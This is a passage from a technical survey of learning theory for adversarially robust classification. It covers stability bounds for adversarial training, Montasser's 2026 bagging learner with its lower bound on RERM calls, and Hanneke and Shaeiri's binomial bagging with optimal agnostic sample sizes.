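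They tested ME-A on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, a large image network. The table shows accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes changes in the network's output within U(x). The extra data are images labeled by a classifier instead of by people.

| Training | Adversarial loss | Adversarial loss, extra data | TRADES | TRADES, extra data |
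|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80% | 58.41% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| ME-A with SGD | 51.66% | 59.14% | 55.23% | 62.76% |

ME-A adds less than one percentage point with the usual adversarial loss and about 3.3 points with TRADES. Extra data add about 7.5 points in every case. The two gains are additive, which fits a bound with one term for the kinks and another for the sample size.

These numbers don't show that smoothing is the cause. Weight averaging, a common practice in training, corresponds to ME-A with λ close to zero, and Xiao and colleagues report that it reaches comparable robust accuracy. Their step size for v is also the usual one for weight averaging. They claim that ME-A's advantage over weight averaging is its proof of stability.

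### How the attack moves during training

Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, object that earlier bounds for adversarial training don't vanish as m grows. They measure how far the attack program's altered input can move when the weights change slightly. If this movement is at most proportional to the change in the weights, their bound on the generalization gap shrinks like 1/m.

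However, this holds only for a fixed number of steps. For non-convex losses, the bound contains a sum that at least doubles with every step and exceeds 10³⁰ after 100 steps, so it is too large to be useful for a normal training run of tens of thousands of steps. The bound still helps identify a specific cause of instability, which is that the standard PGD attack moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so a tiny change in the weights can reverse the direction of a step. For this attack, the 1/m rate fails and the bound tends to a constant proportional to r√p.

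Tian and Mao tested this idea by replacing the sign function with the smooth function tanh(s·x), which approaches the sign function as s grows. On CIFAR-10, smaller values of s gave smaller gaps between training and test error. The test error under the attack used in training rose late in training with s = 100,000 but not with s = 10. But networks trained with the smoother attack were often vulnerable to the standard one even on their own training images, so the gap had narrowed partly because the networks had learned less robustness.

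*Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* studies a method that is faster than standard adversarial training and changes the attack more gradually. Standard training searches for a new attack before every weight update, whereas "free" adversarial training updates the attack and the weights together, using one gradient calculation for both. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024) prove bounds suggesting that the free method has a smaller generalization gap, and they observe this in experiments. Their bound for "fast" adversarial training, which uses one gradient step per attack, is comparable to their bound for the free method.

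These findings seem to conflict with those of Xing and colleagues, whose bound gets worse when the inner search is less accurate. In their simulations, errors in the attack also widened the gap. But a weaker attack can change smoothly with the weights while a stronger one can change abruptly, so the attack's accuracy alone doesn't determine stability.

### Stability and low robust risk

A small gap is useful only if the training loss is also low. A procedure that ignores the data and always returns the same network has u = 0, but its training loss can be high. On the classes from the 2019 impossibility proof, every stable proper learner has a high training loss on some distribution. Its expected robust risk there is at least 1/4, so if u = 0.05, measured on the count of robust errors, its expected robust error on the training sample is at least 20%. A solution of RERM would make no errors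 on that sample, so no proper procedure can both solve RERM and be stable on these classes.

The learners for VC classes instead assume that a solution of RERM is available. Their guarantees bound the robust risk itself, for any perturbation map and without smoothness or convexity. Stability bounds apply to the gradient steps that people run in practice, but they need assumptions about the loss and do not bound the training loss. Montasser's August 2026 proof brings the two approaches closer by comparing votes of RERM solutions trained with and without a given example.

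For convex losses, one can also bound the training loss. Xiao and colleagues show that ME-A, with αT of order √m, comes within order 1/√m of the lowest possible worst-case surrogate loss, which is the best achievable rate. But requiring convexity in the weights essentially restricts the result to linear models, and it still covers only the surrogate loss.

Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, bound the robust risk directly for halfspaces. They assume that the inputs satisfy an anti-concentration condition, which roughly means that no thin slab of the input space contains too much of the data. Many bell-shaped distributions have this property. The labels may be wrong in any pattern. Let OPT be the lowest robust risk of any halfspace. Adversarial training then finds a halfspace whose robust risk is at most of the following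 order:

| Surrogate loss | Attack within Euclidean distance r | Attack on each coordinate by up to r |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | √OPT | p^(1/4)·√OPT + p^(1/2)·OPT |
| Sigmoidal | OPT | p^(1/4)·OPT |

Cross-entropy grows without limit on badly misclassified examples, so a few wrong labels can have a large influence. A sigmoidal loss levels off, but it isn't convex. With OPT = 1% and all constants set to 1, the bounds for Euclidean attacks are 10% for cross-entropy and 1% for the sigmoidal loss. For per-coordinate attacks with p = 3,072, the sigmoidal bound is about 7.4%, while the cross-entropy bound is above 100% and therefore vacuous.

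According to Zou and colleagues, this was the first proof that adversarial training yields robust classifiers when labels are noisy. The proof restricts the inputs and bounds the error by a multiple of OPT or √OPT instead of OPT + ε, so it doesn't contradict the hardness of agnostically learning halfspaces. The earlier algorithm of Montasser and colleagues doesn't restrict the inputs, but it requires the label errors to be random.

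## August 2026: A majority vote of robustly trained classifiers

In August 2026 Montasser proved that robust learning in the realizable setting needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning. The learner is a version of bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains one classifier on each of many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. This version uses RERM to train each classifier. A single RERM solution can have a high robust risk, but solutions from different samples rarely err at the same altered point, so the vote corrects their errors. The learner makes on the order of d\* RERM calls. Montasser also proved that, for some classes, any learner that depends on RERM calls needs at least d\* of them.

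### Bagging in ordinary learning

Without an attacker, ERM is nearly optimal. In the realizable setting it needs a sample of order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, and for some classes every proper learner needs that many examples. The known lower bound for improper learners lacks the factor log(1/ε), and Hanneke showed in 2016 that an improper learner can reach that bound. His learner takes a majority vote of about m^0.79 ERM solutions, trained on subsamples that overlap in a designed pattern.

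Larsen (2023), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that the careful design is unnecessary. It is enough to draw 18·ln(2m/δ) bootstrap samples, run ERM on each and take the majority vote. A bootstrap sample is drawn at random from the training set with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. In Larsen's theorem, each sample can have between 0.02m and m draws. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, bagging needs 262 ERM calls, while Hanneke's learner needs about 1,500.

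The logarithm comes from comparing the actual vote with an imaginary one over all possible bootstrap samples. Suppose more than two thirds of all possible voters are right at some input x. If we draw voters at random, the chance that at least half of them are wrong at x falls exponentially with the number drawn. A logarithmic number of voters therefore leaves only a tiny fraction of inputs on which the actual vote is wrong and the imaginary one is right. In ordinary learning these inputs hardly matter, but an attacker could search for them, so robust learning needs a stronger argument.

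### The algorithm

Montasser's learner takes m training examples in random order, a confidence parameter δ and a RERM procedure. It works as follows:

1. Set the number of voters N to a constant times d\* + log(1/δ).
2. Draw a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1, and keep only the first t training examples.
3. Draw t examples with replacement from this prefix.
4. Run RERM on the drawn examples and store the resulting classifier.
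5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N classifiers, and return their majority vote.

For example, suppose m = 1,000 and the first draw gives t = 600. The learner then makes 600 draws from the first 600 examples. About 380 of these examples appear at least once, and RERM trains without the other 220. The random prefix in step 2 is the only difference from standard bagging, and it is necessary only for proving the high-probability guarantee.

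The theorem covers every class with finite d, every perturbation map and every distribution on which some classifier in H has zero robust risk. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample and the random draws, the robust risk of the vote is at most of order

(d + log(1/δ))/m.

A sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε is therefore enough. This can't be improved in general, because ordinary learning is the special case U(x) = {x}. The new bound doesn't contain the factor d\*, which made the 2019 bound exponential in d for some classes. If each input has at most k alterations, the new bound also removes the factor log k from the sample size for RERM, but the learner is improper and needs more calls.

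This learner also needs less computation than the 2019 learner. It makes about d\* RERM calls instead of roughly m^d, plus on the order of d\*·m further steps. All the calls can run in parallel because no draw depends on an earlier result. If RERM is efficient for some class and attack, and d\* is not too large, robust learning is efficient too. Halfspaces satisfy both conditions in the realizable setting under most attacks that people study.

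Montasser reports using ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same sample size with a different resampling scheme and proof, so an error in the main claim is unlikely. Their paper doesn't contain a lower bound on the number of RERM calls, so that result depends on Montasser's proof alone.

### Two orders of maximum and average

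Let h_S be the classifier that RERM returns on a random sample S of size m. The expected robust risk of this single classifier is

average over (x, y) of [ average over S of [ max over z in U(x) of 1[h_S(z) ≠ y] ] ].

The attacker here chooses z after seeing h_S. For some classes with d = 1, this quantity is at least 1/4 for every m, as the 2019 impossibility proof shows.

Montasser's proof studies a different quantity:

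average over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of [ average over S of 1[h_S(z) ≠ y] ] ].

The second quantity differs from the first only in the order of the supremum over z and the expectation over S. The attacker must now choose z for each x before the sample is drawn, and the inner expectation is the fraction of RERM solutions that err at this z. For every class of finite VC dimension, the second quantity is at most of order d/m, up to a logarithmic factor. So although a typical RERM solution may err somewhere around almost every input, only a small fraction of the solutions err at any one altered point.

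The two quantities can be far apart for the first 2019 class with private points. If there are again 10,000 equally likely inputs and samples of 100, and RERM always returns the classifier that errs near every input missing from the sample, the first quantity is at least 99%.

The second quantity is at most 10⁻²⁰⁰. At most one classifier mislabels any given altered point, and RERM returns that classifier only if the sample consists of one particular set of at most 100 inputs. The chance that all 100 draws come from that set is at most (100/10,000)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰. A majority vote of three different classifiers is right everywhere, since no two of them err at the same point.

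A vote of three copies of the same classifier would repeat all its errors. But RERM can return the same classifier h often only if h already has low robust risk R(h). RERM returns h only when the sample contains no input near which h errs, and a sample of size m meets this condition with probability (1 − R(h))ᵐ. If RERM returns h for half of all samples of size 100, then (1 − R(h))¹⁰⁰ ≥ 1/2, so the robust risk of h is at most 0.7%. The voters are therefore either diverse enough to correct each other's errors or already accurate.

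### Bounding the errors at one altered point

In general, several classifiers may share an error point, so the proof must bound how often this happens. The proof starts from the fixed-alteration idea behind the 2019 learner. Once a list φ assigns one altered point φ(x) to each input x, finding h_S is ordinary learning with a class of VC dimension at most d.

Montasser then uses a recent result about ordinary learning. Let e(x) be the fraction of samples S for which h_S errs at φ(x). The result states that

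average over x of e(x)² ≤ c·d/m

for some constant c. The square is the probability that two classifiers trained on independent samples both err at φ(x). Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved this bound to analyze a vote of three ERM solutions.

To see where it comes from, divide the inputs into groups. Group 1 contains those with e(x) between 1/2 and 1, group 2 those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on. Inputs at which many classifiers err must be rare, because otherwise the training samples would contain enough of them to rule out such classifiers. By ordinary VC theory, the probability of group i is at most of order i·2ⁱ·d/m. Since e(x)² is at most 4·4⁻ⁱ in this group, the group contributes at most the order of i·2⁻ⁱ·d/m to the average. These contributions add up to at most a constant times d/m, however many groups there are. Without the square, the bound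 on each group's contribution would not shrink with i. Montasser notes that the classical bound on the average of e(x) would also work, but would add a factor log(m/d) to the final result.

The bound holds for every φ chosen without looking at S, and φ may depend on anything else. In particular, we may choose for each x the point in U(x) at which RERM errs most often over all possible samples. Nobody could compute this list, since it depends on the unknown distribution, but it exists, and it doesn't depend on the sample that the learner happens to receive. (If no point attains the highest frequency, one that comes arbitrarily close is good enough.)

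With this choice, e(x) becomes the worst-case error frequency

a(x, y) = max over z in U(x) of Pr[ h_S(z) ≠ y ],

and its average square is also at most c·d/m. By Markov's inequality, a(x, y) is then at least θ for at most a fraction c·d/(θ²m) of examples. For example, the inputs with an alteration that fools at least a quarter of all RERM solutions have a total probability of at most 16·c·d/m.

### Leaving out one example

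The argument so far uses classifiers trained on many independent samples, but the learner has only one sample. Bagging replaces the unknown distribution with the uniform distribution over the m training examples. The bound above applies to this distribution too, because VC theory holds for every distribution and some classifier in H is robustly correct on all m examples.

Suppose we make m − 1 draws with replacement from the training set and run RERM. If example i is among the draws, the resulting classifier is right on all of U(xᵢ). It can therefore err at some z in U(xᵢ) only if all draws miss example i, which happens with probability

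(1 − 1/m)^(m−1) ≥ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

Given that example i is missing, the draws have the same distribution as m − 1 draws from the other m − 1 examples. So at every z in U(xᵢ),

error frequency when example i is held out ≤ e · error frequency when it is included in the training set.

Now hold out example i and take the full vote on the rest, in which every possible bootstrap sample contributes one voter. If this vote errs at some z in U(xᵢ), at least half of its voters err there. The error frequency at z with example i back in the training set is then at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18. By the bound from the previous step with θ = 1/(2e), this can happen for at most a fraction

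4e²·c·d/(m − 1)

of the training examples. The leave-one-out error of the full vote is therefore of order d/m, measured with the robust loss. The bound holds for every sample on which some classifier in H makes no robust errors, and not only for most samples.

This step depends on RERM being exact. If training leaves some robust errors on the sample, as adversarial training usually does, a classifier can err at z even when it was trained on example i, and the factor e no longer relates the two frequencies. But the proof holds whichever solution RERM returns, including the worst one, as long as it always returns the same classifier for the same sample.

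As with one-inclusion graphs, a bound on the leave-one-out error also bounds the expected risk. An attacker can't break the argument here, because the full vote is a single classifier fixed before the test input arrives, and the leave-one-out error already accounts for every alteration of the held-out example.

### From an average to a high-probability guarantee

An expected robust risk of 0.1% still allows a very bad result for some samples. Markov's inequality alone guarantees only that the robust risk is at most 10% with probability 99%. In *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) found versions of the one-inclusion rule whose high-probability guarantee is no better than Markov's inequality gives.

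The same four researchers found a remedy in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023), which is to combine predictors trained on many prefixes of the data. Montasser applies it to bagging. Let Bₜ be the full vote trained on the first t examples, for each t from m/4 to m − 1. Test each Bₜ on example t + 1, which it hasn't seen, and count the robust errors. There are two ways to look at this count:

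- In the original order, example t + 1 is a fresh test example for Bₜ. The count therefore estimates the sum of the true robust risks of all the votes.
- In reverse order, suppose we know which t + 1 examples came first, but not their order. Each of them is equally likely to be the last one, so the expected loss is exactly the leave-one-out error on these examples. By the previous step, this is at most C·d/(t + 1) for some constant C.

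The sum of 1/(t + 1) over all the prefixes is at most ln 4, so the expected number of robust errors in all 3m/4 tests is at most C·d·ln 4, regardless of m. The actual number rarely exceeds a constant multiple of this bound by more than the order of log(1/δ). Dividing by the number of tests shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk of the votes Bₜ is of order (d + log(1/δ))/m.

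The learner needs one classifier with this property, so it pools the voters from all the prefixes. To leave room for the final step, the proof uses a stricter standard than a simple majority. Bₜ is weak on an example if at least 1/8 of its voters err together at some alteration of it. The bounds above also hold for weakness, with larger constants. If a fraction q of the votes Bₜ are weak on an example, then at most a fraction q + (1 − q)/8 of the pooled voters can err together at any alteration of it. So if at least 1/4 of them do, q must be at least 1/7. The probability that this happens on a fresh example is therefore at most seven times the average probability that Bₜ is weak on it.

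### Replacing the full vote by about d\* voters

Nobody can compute the pooled vote, because even the shortest prefix has more than 10⁵⁹⁹ possible bootstrap samples when m = 1,000. The algorithm instead draws N voters at random, as in steps 2 to 4.

These N voters must approximate the pooled vote at every point simultaneously, because the attacker can search for a point where they don't. The number of voters needed depends on the dual dimension, as in the last step of the 2019 learner. A constant times (d\* + log(1/δ)) voters are enough for the fraction that err to be within 1/8 of the pooled fraction at every point. So wherever fewer than 1/4 of the pooled voters err, fewer than 3/8 of the N voters err, and their majority is right.

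This step relies on uniform convergence over the dual class. The earlier bound on errors at fixed altered points also uses ordinary uniform convergence over H. The proof avoids only uniform convergence of the robust loss, which fails for some of these classes.

Unlike the 2019 compression proof, the new proof fixes the sample size before thinning begins, so d\* affects only the number of RERM calls.

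The theorem describes how the risk shrinks with m, but the constants in its proof are far too large for practical use. Multiplying them gives a bound on the robust risk of roughly 32,000·c·d/m, apart from the term with δ. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove the underlying bound on squared error frequencies with 62,400·(d + 1)/m in place of c·d/m. With this value, the bound on the robust risk is below 1 only when m exceeds about two billion times d + 1. They don't try to find the smallest constant, and the actual risk may be much lower.

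### When no classifier in H is perfect

For the agnostic setting, Montasser inserts the bagging learner into the 2019 reduction, where it supplies one vote per boosting round. The result is a majority vote of majority votes. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust risk is at most

OPT + C·√( (d·log²m + log(1/δ))/m ),

where OPT is the lowest robust risk in H and C is a constant. The number of RERM calls is at most of order d\*·(log m + log(1/δ)). Only the calls within a boosting round can run in parallel.

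The factor log²m is a by-product of boosting and compression. With natural logarithms and m = 10,000, it is about 85, which makes the term with d about nine times larger than √(d/m). Hanneke and Shaeiri removed this factor in September 2026.

### Why some classes need d\* calls

Since d\* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, the learner may need a number of RERM calls exponential in d. Montasser shows that this is unavoidable if the learner can access the class only through RERM. For every d and every sample size m, he constructs a perturbation map and a family of classes with VC dimension d and d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1. For any learner that makes at most d\* − 1 RERM calls, there is a class in the family and a distribution on which some classifier in that class has zero robust risk, but the learner's robust risk is above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

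The learner in this theorem may be improper and have unlimited computing time. It is given U and can run RERM on any dataset, look up the label that a returned classifier gives to any point, and combine the returned classifiers in any way. But it isn't told which class in the family it is learning.

Each class contains a huge number of classifiers, one of which is the target with zero robust risk. Every altered point has a correct label and a list of at most B = 2ᵈ − 1 classifiers that get it wrong, while all the others get it right. Every such list occurs once for each possible correct label. So for any B classifiers, there is an altered point that they all get wrong, but no altered point is misclassified by B + 1 classifiers.

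Each training or test example has a random label y and a random set A of classifiers, which contains almost all of them but never the target. The attacker can change the example to any point whose correct label is y and whose list contains only members of A. The attacker can therefore fool any classifier in A, but not the target.

For d = 2, B is 3 and d\* is 7. Any three different classifiers include at least two that aren't the target, and these two err together at some altered point on more than 99.9% of the examples, so a majority vote of the three has a robust risk above 99.9%. A vote of seven different classifiers never errs, because at most three of them can be wrong at once. For every d, the vote of any d\* = 2B + 1 different classifiers is right at every altered point. The theorem shows that no other way of combining d\* − 1 classifiers can replace this vote.

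### The hidden target

The learner would succeed if RERM returned the target, so the construction makes the class large enough that many other classifiers also have no robust errors on the sample. On each example, a non-target classifier is absent from A with a probability of only 0.001/d\*, so any given one rarely avoids robust errors on all m examples. But the class is so large that thousands of them do on average.

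The remaining classifiers all fit the sample equally well, and any of them could be the target. With fewer than d\* calls, the chance that RERM returns the target is below 0.1%. The construction uses an enormous class, with about 1.8 × 10³⁸ classifiers for d = 1 and m = 10. Because the size of the class depends on m, the theorem doesn't provide a single class that serves as a counterexample for every sample size.

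### Two points that look the same

Without the target, the learner must infer the right labels from the classifiers it has. Suppose d = 1, so B = 1 and d\* = 3, and RERM has returned two classifiers, f₁ and f₂. Consider a point z⁺ with correct label +1 at which only f₁ errs, and a point z⁻ with correct label −1 at which only f₂ errs:

| Point | f₁ | f₂ | Target and all other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
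| z⁺ | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| z⁻ | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The returned classifiers give the same pair of answers at both points, so no rule that uses only these answers can label both correctly. A third classifier would distinguish the two points. In general, one can divide up to 2B returned classifiers into two groups of at most B. The first group answers −1 and the second +1 at both points, so the first errs at z⁺ and the second at z⁻.

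The learner could still memorize the correct labels of individual points from the training data, so the construction uses many separate blocks, each with its own copy of all the points in a secret random order. A test example almost always comes from a block that has no examples in the training sample. The learner can evaluate the returned classifiers on that block and find the two points, but exchanging z⁺ and z⁻ would change none of the answers it receives.

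The attacker uses z⁺ if the example's label is +1, and z⁻ if it is −1. If the two points are u and v, there are four equally likely cases, since either point can be z⁺ and the label can be +1 or −1. Whatever labels the learner has assigned to u and v, it is wrong in exactly two of these cases. For instance, if it labels both points +1, it errs whenever the example's label is −1. If it labels u as +1 and v as −1, it errs whenever v is z⁺, whatever the example's label.

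When several classifiers fit the data, RERM's choice among them could in principle still reveal a few of the secrets about the order of the points. But each call returns one of K classifiers, so it can convey at most about log K units of information, and the construction has so many blocks that the calls reveal almost nothing about an average block. For d = 1 and m = 10, about 88 million blocks are enough.

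After allowing for these small probabilities, the expected robust risk is above 0.49. Since the risk can't exceed 1, it is above 1/5 with probability at least (0.49 − 0.2)/0.8, or about 0.36.

### Three calls in ordinary learning

Ordinary learning has no such barrier. An algorithm can divide the sample into three equal parts, run ERM on each, and take the majority vote. The vote errs at x only if at least two of the three classifiers err there. By the bound on squared error frequencies, each of the three pairs errs together with probability at most of order d/m. Aden-Ali and colleagues used this argument to prove that three ERM calls achieve the optimal expected error. In June 2026 Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved that the same vote also achieves the optimal error of order (d + log(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ.

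This argument doesn't carry over to the robust loss, because the attacker chooses the point after the three classifiers are fixed. Two classifiers may rarely both err at any point chosen in advance and still both err at some point near almost every input, as in the class with d = 2.

In ordinary learning, one ERM call is enough to learn any class of finite VC dimension, and the other two only reduce the sample size by a factor of log(1/ε). But in robust learning, for the classes in the lower bound, a learner that makes only d\* − 1 calls can fail however many examples it has.

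The lower bound applies only when RERM is the learner's only source of information about the class. A learner that knows H completely could work out RERM's answers without calling it. Someone who trains a network knows its architecture and can inspect its weights, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that uses this knowledge to succeed with fewer training runs. The bound also concerns the worst case over classes. For example, d\* is only 1 in the 2019 classes with private points near a fixed group of inputs.

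## September 2026: The optimal sample size, also when no classifier is perfect

In September 2026 Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the last logarithmic factors from the agnostic setting. For every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to come within ε of the lowest robust risk in H, and ordinary learning needs a sample of the same order. Independently of Montasser, they also proved the realizable bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, using a different resampling method and a much shorter proof. They conclude that robustness does not increase the order of the sample size. This is true in the worst case, but on a particular distribution robust learning can still need far more data than ordinary learning.

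### Binomial bagging

Hanneke and Shaeiri call their method binomial bagging. The learner tosses a coin for each of the m training examples, keeps the example if the coin shows heads, and runs RERM on the examples it kept. There are 2ᵐ equally likely subsets. Write h_A for the classifier that RERM returns on subset A. The score of a point z is the fraction of these classifiers that label it +1:

b(z) = (number of subsets A with h_A(z) = +1) / 2ᵐ

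In the realizable setting, the learner takes a majority vote over all subsets, predicting +1 when the score is at least 1/2 and −1 otherwise.

Suppose H consists of thresholds on a line, the attacker can move an input by up to 1, and the sample contains the input 2 with label −1 and the input 8 with label +1. A threshold is robustly right on the first example if it is above 3, and on the second if it is at most 7. RERM might return the threshold 1 for the empty subset, 4 for the first example alone, 7 for the second alone and 5 for both. The point 3 then has a score of 1/4, because only the threshold 1 labels it +1, and the point 6 has a score of 3/4. The vote switches from −1 to +1 at 4, so it is robustly right on both examples.

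The bootstrap samples in Montasser's learner contain repeats, and a given example is missing from at least 37% of them. Here each example is missing from exactly half of the subsets, which makes the counting easier.

### At most 60d leave-one-out mistakes

Suppose some classifier in H makes no robust errors on the sample. Let q be the number of examples i for which the full vote on the other m − 1 examples is wrong on at least one alteration of example i. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60d, however large the sample is and whatever the attacker can do.

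For each of the q examples, we fix a witness zᵢ in U(xᵢ) at which the vote errs. At least half of the subsets that omit example i then produce a classifier that errs at zᵢ. The witnesses depend on the votes but are the same for all subsets, so in the rest of the proof the attacker can use only one point per example.

1. **Count the errors.** There are 2^(m−1) subsets that omit a given example, and at least half of them produce an error at its witness. Over all q examples, that makes at least q·2^(m−2) errors. With 2ᵐ subsets in total, the average classifier h_A errs at q/4 or more of the witnesses.
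2. **Find the subsets with many errors.** Let s be the fraction of subsets whose classifier errs at q/5 or more witnesses. No classifier errs at more than q, so the average is at most s·q + (1 − s)·q/5. This must be at least q/4, which gives s ≥ 1/16.
3. **Count the error patterns.** The pattern of a subset is the set of examples at whose witnesses h_A errs. It depends only on the labels that h_A gives to q fixed points. By the Sauer lemma, there are at most (eq/d)^d patterns.
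4. **Count the subsets that share a pattern.** RERM returns a classifier that is right at every alteration of every example it was trained on. If h_A errs at zᵢ, then A must omit example i. A subset with a pattern of q/5 or more examples has to omit all of them, so at most 2^(m−q/5) subsets can share that pattern.

At least 2ᵐ/16 subsets have such a large pattern, so

2ᵐ/16 ≤ (eq/d)^d · 2^(m−q/5), or equivalently 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

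For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 2¹² = 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, because the left side doubles whenever q grows by 5, while the right side grows only in proportion to q. For general d and q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d, which is larger than the right side, about 16·163^d, for every d ≥ 1. So q is below 60d.

The proof applies the Sauer lemma to the labels that H gives to fixed points. It never counts patterns of robust loss, of which there may be 2^q.

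The leave-one-out error is therefore at most 60d/m, which also bounds the expected robust risk of the vote after training on m − 1 examples. With d = 10 and m = 100,000, the bound is 0.6%. At the same step, Montasser's proof has about 1.8 million in place of 60, even with the best published constant for the squared error frequencies. Neither constant is likely to be tight. For d = 1 and q = 60, the exact count in the Sauer lemma is 61 patterns, but the formula above allows 163.

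To get a guarantee with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri also combine votes trained on many prefixes of the sample. The combined majority can err at a point only if at least half of the prefix votes err there, so its robust risk is at most twice their average robust risk. For a prefix of length t, about d\* + log(m/δ) randomly chosen subsets can replace the full set of 2ᵗ subsets. Because the number of prefixes grows with m, this version makes more RERM calls than Montasser's learner, which draws a prefix at random for each call.

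When U(x) = {x}, the same argument gives an elementary proof of the optimal bound for ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that their main technical ideas came from an extensive exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, though the counting proof, at least, is easy to check by hand.

### Kept and omitted examples when no classifier is perfect

Step 4 fails in the agnostic setting because RERM may return a classifier that errs on its training examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare the errors on kept and omitted examples.

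For each example i, consider the classifiers trained on subsets that omit it. Let pᵢ be the largest fraction of them that err together at a single point of U(xᵢ), and fix such a point as the witness. Let r be the lowest number of robust errors that any classifier in H makes on the whole sample. Now draw a random subset A and count the errors of h_A at the witnesses:

- On kept examples, h_A makes at most r/2 errors on average. No classifier in H makes fewer robust errors on A, and the best classifier for the whole sample makes on average half of its r errors there.
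- On omitted examples, h_A makes (p₁ + … + pₘ)/2 errors on average, because the coin omits each example half the time.

The number of errors on omitted examples minus the number on kept ones is a sum of errors with random signs. At fixed witnesses, no classifier in H can correlate with random signs any better than it could without an attacker, so the average difference is at most of order √(dm). It follows that

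p₁ + … + pₘ ≤ r + C·√(dm)

for some constant C. After division by m, the average of the pᵢ exceeds the best robust error rate on the sample by at most C·√(d/m).

The same calculation also works when training is imperfect. If every run's robust training error is η higher than that of the best classifier in H, the bound on the average of the pᵢ rises by at most η. The realizable proofs, by contrast, fail with even one robust error on a training example.

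### Why the threshold has to be learned

A majority vote errs on an example when pᵢ is at least 1/2, so its error rate can be twice the average of the pᵢ. Suppose that 60% of the examples have label −1 and a witness with a score of 0.5, and that all voters are right on the rest. The average of the pᵢ is then 0.3, but the majority vote errs on 60% of the examples. With a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the vote would make no errors.

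A suitable threshold always exists. If an example has label −1 and its highest score in U(x) is 0.3, only thresholds up to 0.3 cause a robust error. If its label is +1 and its lowest score is 0.7, only thresholds above 0.7 do. In both cases, a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 causes a robust error with probability 0.3, which is pᵢ. The average error over all thresholds is therefore the average of the pᵢ, and at least one threshold has an error no higher than that.

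The full learner finds such a threshold with held-out data:

1. Divide the sample into thirds of k examples each.
2. For each t from k to 2k − 1, compute the binomial-bagging score of the first t examples.
3. Average these k scores to get a single score g.
4. On the last third, find the threshold u for which the rule "predict +1 if g(z) ≥ u" makes the fewest robust errors, and return this rule.

With m = 9,000, for instance, the learner averages the scores of the prefixes with 3,000 to 5,999 examples and chooses the threshold on examples 6,001 to 9,000. Example 6,000 appears only in the proof, as a fresh test for the longest prefix.

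Choosing u takes little data because each held-out example reduces to one number. This number is the highest score in U(x) if the label is −1, and the lowest if the label is +1. A robust error of the rule is then an ordinary error of a threshold on a line, and the class of such thresholds has VC dimension 1.

### Truncating the loss

The excess C·√(dm) in the bound on the sum doesn't shrink when r is small, so it is far too large for problems where some classifier in H is nearly perfect. To improve it, the proof subtracts a level α from each pᵢ and replaces negative results with 0. If n examples have pᵢ above α, their truncated losses add up to at most

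r + C·√(dn) − αn ≤ r + C²d/(4α).

The last step holds because C·√(dn) − αn is at most C²d/(4α) for every n. With C = 1, d = 10, m = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the excess falls from about 316 to 25 and no longer grows with the sample size.

Truncation increases the error bound slightly. If the random threshold lies between α and 1 − α, the probability of an error on an example is at most the truncated loss divided by 1 − 2α. For α = 0.1, this increases the bound by a quarter.

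The high-probability bound comes from going through the sample forwards and backwards, as in Montasser's proof. Random fluctuations again multiply the bound by about 1 + α and add a term of order log(1/δ)/α to the total loss.

With OPT for the lowest robust risk in H, all these steps together give

R(ĥ) ≤ OPT + C·( α·OPT + (d + log(1/δ))/(αm) )

for any α up to 1/8 and a larger constant C. The learner doesn't use α, so we can choose the best value afterwards. A large α is best when OPT is close to zero, and a small one when OPT is high. The learner therefore adapts to the difficulty of the problem without knowing OPT or d.

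### The main theorem and its two special cases

The best choice of α gives Hanneke and Shaeiri's main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ĥ) ≤ OPT + C·( √(OPT·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ).

This is a first-order bound, which means that the excess depends on OPT itself. It has two corollaries:

- If OPT = 0, only the last term remains, and a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε is enough.
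- Since OPT is never above 1, a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough in every case.

Montasser's agnostic bound came from the 2019 reduction to the realizable setting and contains an extra factor of log²m. The table compares the two bounds for d = 10, δ = 0.01 and m = 10,000, with all constants set to 1.

| Lowest robust risk in H | Excess in the first-order bound | Excess in the bound with log²m |
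|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15% | 29% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 29% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 29% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 29% |

The true constants are larger, so the table shows only how the bounds depend on OPT and m.

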